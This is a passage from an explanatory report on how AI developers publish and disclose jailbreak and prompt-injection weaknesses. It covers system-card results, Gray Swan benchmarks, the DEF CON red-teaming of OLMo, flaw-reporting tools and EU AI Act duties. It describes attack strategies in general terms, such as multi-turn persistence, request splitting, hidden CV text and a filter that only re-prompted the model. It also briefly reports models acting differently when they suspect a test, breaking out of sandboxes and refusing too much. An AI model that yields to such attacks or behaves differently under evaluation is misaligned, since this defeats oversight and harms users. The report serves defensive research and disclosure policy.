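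A second test uses attackers that read each reply and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. It plots the results against the number of attacks allowed, and the model passes at a given number only if it gives no unsafe help in any of those attacks. A model that withstands nine attacks and gives unsafe help on the tenth would average 90%, but under this rule it fails once ten attacks are allowed.

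A budget curve shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. Cisco had asked for something similar after its tests in May. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* (2026), Cisco wants developers to publish multi-turn success rates with every release, broken down by the attacker's strategy, such as role-play or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. It also wants them to hold back a model for further review if it gets more than three percentage points worse in the categories where attacks work best.

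The OpenAI card includes an internal and an external result for prompt injection. In the internal test of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and its predecessor 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. These factors aren't strictly comparable because the two tests count differently. OpenAI also based the internal test on GPT-Red and trained Astra against GPT-Red, which would make progress look faster on that test than on others. The external result is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle attacks from strangers.

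The tested configuration also changes within the chapter. The jailbreak results are for the model on its own, whereas Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. A reader skimming the chapter could easily assume that both results describe the same system.

OpenAI's card has a dated change log, which is useful in a document that people will cite for months. According to the log, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI also removed a chart from the alignment chapter to avoid confusion. Under the rule Arnold and colleagues proposed for FactSheets, OpenAI would have kept the chart and put the new explanation beside it.

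### Two figures for the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, and both figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| When Gray Swan collected them | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Developer's own new model, 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0% | Astra: 8.5% |
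| Safeguards on the developer's own model | Off | On |

The most obvious reason for the gap is that the companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set includes later attacks, which participants wrote when they had more experience and could target newer models. The companies may also have tested different versions of Sol. Anthropic reached it through OpenAI's public service, which may include safeguards, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models sometimes come from later versions than the ones it launched. Neither company has published enough to show how much each difference contributed.

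Because of this gap, combining figures from the two cards can mislead. A reader who compared Anthropic's 20.0% for Sol with OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra would conclude that OpenAI had cut the rate by a little over half. OpenAI's own figures, measured on one set of attacks, show a cut of more than two thirds.

Sol's results allow a rough conversion between the cards, but not one reliable enough to rank two models. Sol scored 27.0 / 20.0 = 1.35 times as high in OpenAI's test as in Anthropic's, so Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's test would correspond to 8.5 / 1.35 = 6.3% in Anthropic's, between Opus 5 and Muse Spark. This assumes that OpenAI's larger set raises every model's rate by the same factor, which there is good reason to doubt. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, describe a competition in which attacks that worked on one model often failed completely on another.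 For comparison with Anthropic's results, 6.3% may still be a better guess than 8.5%.

The choice of attacks affects even comparisons within a card. Anthropic removed duplicates and kept attacks that had worked well across several models. The resulting set measures weaknesses that models share and tends to miss a weakness unique to one model, which makes that model's score look too good. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the opposite problem because participants had attacked it directly in the competition that produced the attacks, so Anthropic marks its result as not directly comparable.

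A test that uses more attacks isn't necessarily more thorough. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small language model with two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried three new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 tasks and the one trained on the smaller collection failed in 11.

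The numbers are small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with different wording. One tool met its own variety requirement by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant text. A system card would therefore be more informative if it gave the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of attacks.

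### The newest models

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published and found that only Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 separated prompt injection results by setting, with four settings. OpenAI's September card narrowed the difference by including Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and computer use, but it gives only one overall figure.

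On 1 December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, so customers no longer depend entirely on what each developer chooses to publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that the lowest success rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models did much worse. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) gives rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

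This is a large change for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate in the earlier competition. In November 2025, The Decoder reported rates of up to 92% for a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro. Argon's 2.3% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% from July, because Gray Swan now uses version 2.0 of its benchmark.

For jailbreaks, the tracker measures how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

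| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try again, and iAfrica reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In a separate contest that Gray Swan ran in late November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron's rate on the injection benchmark was much higher, at 94.3%, partly because that figure counts up to 15 selected attacks rather than single attempts by contestants.

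Some of the developers' claims about their newest models are harder to assess. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that its safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks it eliminated were false alarms. But a more lenient filter would also block fewer requests, so a customer would need both versions' attack success rates on the same test to check the claim.

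When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was much easier to take over in the browser than later Opus models, at least without safeguards. A prompt injection rate for Fable alone would not cover the answers Opus 4.8 gives.

The newest models also suspect more often that they are in a test. Anthropic found this for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and says it makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5, however, voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. A model that recognises an obviously planted email as part of a test might resist it and still obey a more natural one. How much this lowers the published injection rates is unknown.

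### When a new model does worse

Developers report some results that reflect badly on a new model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5, an earlier model, is more robust in coding and in the browser. It also reports that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests as a coding agent, compared with 92.4% for Sonnet 5. But the more cautious Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of the legitimate but sensitive tasks, while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. By publishing both rates, Anthropic shows that Opus 5's lower refusal rate came with fewer unnecessary refusals.

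OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is more direct. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and adds that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's latest release scored slightly lower on some measures of harmlessness. Mowshowitz isn't worried, since most rates remain very high, and suspects that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether a small decline reflects a worse model or a poor test unless the developer publishes some of the disputed answers.

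### Tests that developers drop

Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped tests that their models had nearly mastered. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, starting with the Sonnet 5 card. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". It now describes another test as saturated, because Astra scores 99.99% when users try to override instructions from OpenAI or from developers building on the model.

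Developers have a good reason to replace these tests, since a company can learn more by spending the effort on a harder one. But results from the new test can't be compared directly with earlier results. On one Gray Swan benchmark in November 2025, attackers given ten attempts broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases. On another in July 2026, attackers given 15 attempts broke Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. Opus 5 is very probably more robust, but nobody can calculate how much more from these figures.

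When a test changes, developers keep some comparability between model cards by running the previous model on the new test. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5%, and OpenAI ran Sol. Each card's results can then be compared with the previous card's, provided the older model still runs in the same version and with the same settings, but comparisons across a few releases are weak.

A retired test can still serve as a minimum standard. OpenAI already reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. It could continue the public record by adding the results to each card in a single line. Readers could then see a drop from 99% to 90% on an old test, which would be important even if a score of 99% is no longer news.

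### The price of publishing more

The Opus 4.8 card shows that publishing detailed results can bring a developer unfavorable headlines. It reported that 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. VentureBeat put the 31% in a headline, which also said that this was before safeguards. Developers who published no comparable browser result faced no such headline. Two months later, the zero for Opus 5 drew favorable coverage. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026), an article in The Decoder, called the result a big deal, partly because OpenAI had said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

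The developer that publishes the most can look the least safe when its results are poor, because readers have little evidence for judging developers that publish less. The easiest way for a company to avoid this is to report fewer settings, or only results with safeguards on. Anthropic hasn't done this so far, and its openness earns it some credit with specialists. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz called OpenAI's spring card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. When a developer leaves out a measurement, outsiders may also publish worse figures. VentureBeat reported that the testing company Promptfoo had raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using several turns, when OpenAI's own card had no equivalent measurement.

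Developers have reasons for leaving things out besides their reputation. Anthropic gave some of its reasons when it asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft of the Opus 5 alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. It wanted to avoid disclosing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it could not support. Mythos 5 had access to those discussions, and its review described the chapter as honest but identified two main shortfalls, after which Anthropic revised the text. The check is unusual because hardly any outsider could read the discussions, but it is not independent, since Anthropic built the reviewer and chose what it could access.

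OpenAI repeatedly warns that its harder tests don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. That limitation is a fair reason to explain the figures carefully, but a weak reason to withhold them.

If an outsider tests every model in the same way, a developer gains nothing by staying silent. FAR.AI did this for jailbreaks in July, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also announced a minimum standard, which lists publicly documented attacks that any leading model should withstand. Attackers can break a model that fails this standard with methods other developers already stop. In its tracker announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings.

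Gray Swan has close ties to the companies it ranks. According to the Bosnian-language Forbes article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The results don't suggest favouritism. OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's on the injection benchmark in July, and Nvidia, which helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's tests, made the model with the worst injection rate.

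The heavy reliance on one supplier, Gray Swan, is a more practical concern. It built the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, helped build the benchmark in both companies' cards, and runs the public tracker. It sensibly keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking them. If Gray Swan's contestants and tools overlook a kind of attack, the two cards and the tracker could all miss it.

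## Who should be told about a weakness, and how much

Gray Swan publishes how often attacks succeed against each model but keeps most of the attacks private. Anyone who documents a weakness has to make a similar choice. Users and companies that build on a model need to know about its flaws to use it safely. But *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same information can guide attackers before the developer has fixed anything.

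### Withholding and publishing

The case for withholding details is strongest for an attack that works exactly as written, such as a jailbreak prompt, because anyone can copy it and a fix may take months. OpenAI took about three months to fix the email attack that made ChatGPT leak private data. If the researcher who reported it had published the method immediately, criminals could have used it throughout that time.

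Security researchers often wait to publish a flaw until the developer has fixed it. This works well for ordinary software because a programmer can usually repair the faulty code, but a language model has no faulty line to fix. Its developer can train it on the known attack or add a filter, but a reworded version of the attack may still work, much as new adversaries beat KataGo after its developer had trained it against the first one. Developers also can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

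People who favour publishing argue that attackers will find the weaknesses anyway, because attacks transfer between models and anyone can keep sending queries. Users can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. They may not learn about it from experience either, because a successful attack on an agent may leave no sign in the agent's answer.

How easily attackers can find an unpublished weakness depends on the model. FAR.AI estimated in July that a published universal jailbreak would save a beginner about $58 in search costs for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. Keeping a working attack secret therefore does little to protect a weak model but much more to protect a robust one.

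The argument about users is sound, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. A company deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know how often attacks succeed and under what conditions, but it doesn't need to see the text of the attacks.

| Published information | Use to a buyer or user | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and threat model | Choosing a model and limiting what it may do | Choosing a target |
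| Tasks and settings where attacks succeed | Avoiding those tasks or having a person check them | Knowing where to start |
| General method, such as persisting after a refusal | Designing tests and filters | Skipping part of the search |
| Text of a working attack | Checking whether a particular system is vulnerable | Attacking at once |

Even a success rate helps attackers a little, because they can pick the weakest model. This matters mainly for jailbreaks, where the attacker chooses the model. But such an attacker could learn most of what a ranking shows with little effort. For example, someone who tried 50 of FAR.AI's random combinations on Grok 4.5 would have about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. With indirect prompt injection, the victim has already chosen the model, so a ranking helps buyers more than attackers.

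Examples of failures are harder to judge. The entry for SignReader, the invented sign classifier, includes an example in which two grey strips on a stop sign made the classifier read it as "Speed limit 50". Buyers should know that such a simple attack works on stop signs, but a reader could try it with some tape. The developer could keep the example in the card and give the exact size and position of the strips only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

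Secrecy also protects the developer's reputation, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer left something out for security or because it was embarrassing. The developer can reduce this problem by stating in the model card that it has withheld details, what kind they are, and who outside the company has seen them.

### A staged release

The organisers of the 2026 prompt injection competition gave different people different amounts of information. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and divided the results as follows.

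| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Success rates for all 13 models, software for running the scenarios without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Qwen |
| People who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |
| Developers that were partners in the competition | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | All the competition data |

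This division fairly closely follows the distinction between reporting how often attacks succeed and sharing the attacks themselves. Buyers can compare those rates across models. Researchers can write their own attacks and test them with the public software. The people who can repair a closed model receive the attacks that worked on it.

The exception is the 95 published attacks on Qwen. The organisers chose attacks that had failed on every closed model, so publishing them put few customers of the large American developers at risk. People who run Qwen have less protection. Dziemian's group names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios, but not Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so it is unclear whether Alibaba received the data on its own model. The added danger is probably modest because anyone can download Qwen and search for attacks privately, with full access to its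 weights.

The choice also limits what outside researchers can learn. An attack that works only on Qwen reveals little about weaknesses many models share, and the attacks most useful for studying those weaknesses are also the most dangerous to publish.

Dividing the data by developer also has a drawback. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, but a rival that receives only the attacks on its own closed models and on open-weight ones may never see them. Developers presumably don't want to give competitors a list of ways to break their products. Only Gray Swan and the two government institutes can compare all the attacks and warn a developer about one first used against another developer's model.

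Attacks also become less useful as developers train new models to resist them, and the organisers hope to update the benchmark every quarter. Releasing old attacks on an agreed date would let outsiders check the published rates at little risk, at least for models that few people still use.

### Testing a model against its own documentation

Every record of a model's failures goes out of date, because people keep finding weaknesses after release. In August 2024, the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted an exercise that turned such discoveries into changes to a model card. The exercise covered OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter that checks for harmful prompts and answers. The event's model card included deliberately ambitious claims, such as that OLMo was designed for all common uses of a language model.

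Participants had to show that OLMo didn't behave as its model card described, that the failure was important, and that their evidence supported it. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Staff responsible for OLMo's safety judged the reports and changed the card when a report convinced them.

The most common reason for rejection was that a report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing a systematic flaw. One example isn't enough because language models sometimes fail by chance. If a model gives a bad answer to 1% of prompts of a certain kind, someone who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Readers who see only the bad answer can't tell this model from one that fails half the time. The organisers therefore logged every prompt and answer, so that participants couldn't hide the attempts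 that hadn't produced a bad answer.

The organisers also had to change the rewards during the event. On the first day, they added a $50 payment for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. So many single jailbreaks arrived that the organisers stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated by the stricter rules but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the engineer would have continued without the early $50 payments, but they recommend limiting such payments.

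A participant with a background in policy research asked OLMo for legal advice, a use that the model card implied but didn't mention. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or invented. This was a realistic danger, because lawyers had already submitted court papers citing fictitious cases from other chatbots. The staff changed the card to rule out legal advice, which the institute had already done in a separate document that the participants hadn't seen.

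McGregor's group expect the new warning to make such harm much less likely among responsible users. They did not test this, and a warning helps only people who read it. The episode shows that a warning in one document can't make up for an overly broad claim in another.

The judges also discovered a problem with their set-up while reading the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. It did not block the prompt, so OLMo could still comply with it. This made jailbreaks easier than the staff had expected, and the participants could not see how the two parts were connected. Documentation for OLMo alone would not have shown the problem, so McGregor's group recommend reporting performance for the complete system.

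A developer can list the uses it forbids and extend the list whenever someone finds a dangerous one, which is how the staff dealt with legal advice. Or it can list the uses for which it has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think it is probably best to combine the two. The second approach is especially useful against attackers, because nobody can list in advance every use they might exploit.

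Handling reports takes time and expertise. The judges likened each report to a small scientific paper under review, and looked at it closely only after it had passed some quick checks. They needed legal advice and advice on whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor's group suggests that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider ruling out that use.

The exercise is a better guide to running such a programme than to how many flaws a typical card contains. The organisers had made the card easy to contradict, and most participants were hackers who tried to get past the filter. People who use a model at work would probably report more varied problems. The judges were also assessing their own product, although volunteers helped participants argue their case.

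### Getting a report to the right people

Participants at DEF CON could walk up to the judges' table, but a researcher who finds a flaw outside such an event may not know whom to tell. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

They found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The forms have between seven and 53 fields, and some accept only certain kinds of problem. Google's programme for security flaws, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports on three. A researcher whose attack works on several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each, since there is little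 evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. If the researcher reports to only one company, the others may remain vulnerable.

Many forms also fail to collect what developers need. To reproduce a flaw, a developer must know the model, its exact version and settings, and whether the reporter used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free text box. Only two, from Google and from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about whether the flaw is already public, which affects how urgently the recipient should act.

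Longpre's group built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
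2. The form asks further questions that depend on these answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a detailed report can fill up to 30.
3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model involved.
4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to chosen developers, security agencies and databases in one go.

The definition of a flaw covers any behaviour or condition that could allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has attacked the model or suffered harm. A researcher could therefore use the same form to report an adversarial example, a jailbreak or a planted instruction.

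Sending a report to more recipients warns more people who can act on it, but also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a working attack before anyone has fixed the weakness, the risk is 2% with one recipient and about 18% (1 − 0.98^10) with ten independent recipients. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that pooled reports could attract attackers. Their tool does not store reports centrally, which removes one obvious target, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy. A reporter could also send the description and success rate widely and the attack text only to affected developers.

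Adoption is at an early stage. When the paper appeared, several organisations had committed to connecting their systems to the tool. CERT, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped to develop it. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Longpre's group then removed some obstacles, for example by adding an "unknown" option. The group have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

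After a flaw is reported to a developer, someone still has to correct the model card so that users learn of it, as the Allen Institute's staff did during the event. A dated change log like the one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra would be a good place to record each confirmed flaw, its effect on the published results and the date of any fix.

### What EU law requires of high-risk systems

Most of the disclosure described so far is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes some of it compulsory, with different rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

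*Article 15* of the EU AI Act explicitly names adversarial examples. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", as well as attacks on training data and on confidentiality.

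The EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and specifies no threat model. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues) identifies shortcomings in these rules and in those for the largest models, and tries to connect the legal terms with the language of machine learning research.

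In Article 15, "robustness" refers to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under "cybersecurity". Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both kinds of problem. A provider could therefore report good robustness after testing only with random noise, and a buyer might take this to mean that the system resists attacks.

*Article 13* requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for the organisations that use it. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A provider that knows a certain kind of attack works must therefore warn its customers about it, at least in general terms. The article doesn't specifically require the number of attempts or the attacker's knowledge,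 two of the details a buyer needs to interpret a success rate.

The provider must also keep a technical file. Under *Annex IV*, this file must describe the test procedures, data and metrics, and contain test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also describe the cybersecurity measures in place. This goes further than the documentation standards Appel reviewed, which often leave security out. The annex does not mention adversarial attacks, so how much detail the file must give about them will depend on how authorities and standards bodies interpret the general wording.

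The instructions are public for many systems, but the technical file is not. Annex VIII requires providers to enter the instructions in an EU database, but not the technical file, and Article 71 makes most of that database public. The database covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, but not high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts. Providers don't have to submit instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

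When instructions are public, the provider again has to decide how much to disclose about a weakness. For example, a program that ranks job applications might rank people higher if they hide certain text in their CVs. If the instructions quote the text, applicants can find it in the database and copy it. Without quoting the text, the provider could still warn employers that hidden text can change the ranking, report how often this happened in its tests, and advise them to check each file for hidden text.

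None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment to the Act postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

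Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could greatly affect public health, safety or society. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives both thresholds and notes that the higher one is under review.

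Adversarial testing is compulsory only for models with systemic risk. Article 55 sets out the duty, and *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these rules, calls for providers to evaluate such models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply.

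Under the Act, authorities can get far more information than the public can. Article 53 requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The authorities must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The only document the article requires developers to publish is a summary of the training content, which is of little use to someone worried about attacks.

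Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has separate provisions for the regulator and the public. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that Measure 10.1 covers the extra documentation that Annex XI of the Act requires for models with systemic risk. Developers must keep a detailed description of their safeguards and their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after releasing the model, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

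Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment and safeguards, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Document | Contents relevant to attacks | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a high-risk system | Tested robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that affect them | Organisations that use the system, and the public for many systems |
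| Technical file for a high-risk system | Test methods, signed reports and security measures | Authorities |
| Full evaluation record for a model with systemic risk | Detailed results, strategies and safeguards | The AI Office, on request |
| Published summary under the code | General results and safeguards, with sensitive details removed | The public |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Capabilities and limitations | Those companies |

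This arrangement resembles the staged release of the competition data, but Gray Swan published a success rate for every model it tested, while the code lets a developer publish a general description without any rates. The detailed injection results in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards therefore go beyond what the code requires.

A company that builds on a model has a stronger claim to information than an ordinary reader. If it believes that the developer has broken the rules, including those on documentation, it can complain to the Commission. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. The company could argue that a high rate of successful prompt injections is a limitation it needed to know about. Article 53 does not mention attacks, so the outcome would depend on how the Commission reads "limitations".

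Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on them, unless the models pose a systemic risk. Many small models on Hugging Face probably fall below the lower threshold anyway. Article 53 therefore does little to improve the thin model cards that researchers found there. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, the rules for high-risk systems still apply to that system.

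### Reporting harm after release

Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report is due within a fixed time after the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights
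- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Developers must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. The final report has to analyse the cause, including the inputs used and any way someone got around the safeguards. If an attack caused the harm, the regulator should therefore receive its details.

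A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates without harming anyone would not normally be a serious incident. The code calls a situation that could have led to a serious incident a "near miss", and developers must report patterns of near misses only if they appear connected to an actual incident. The FLARE-AI form accepts reports of such flaws before anyone has been harmed, but it does not format them for regulators such as the AI Office. Some of the organisations that receive these reports can forward them to the relevant authorities through their own channels.
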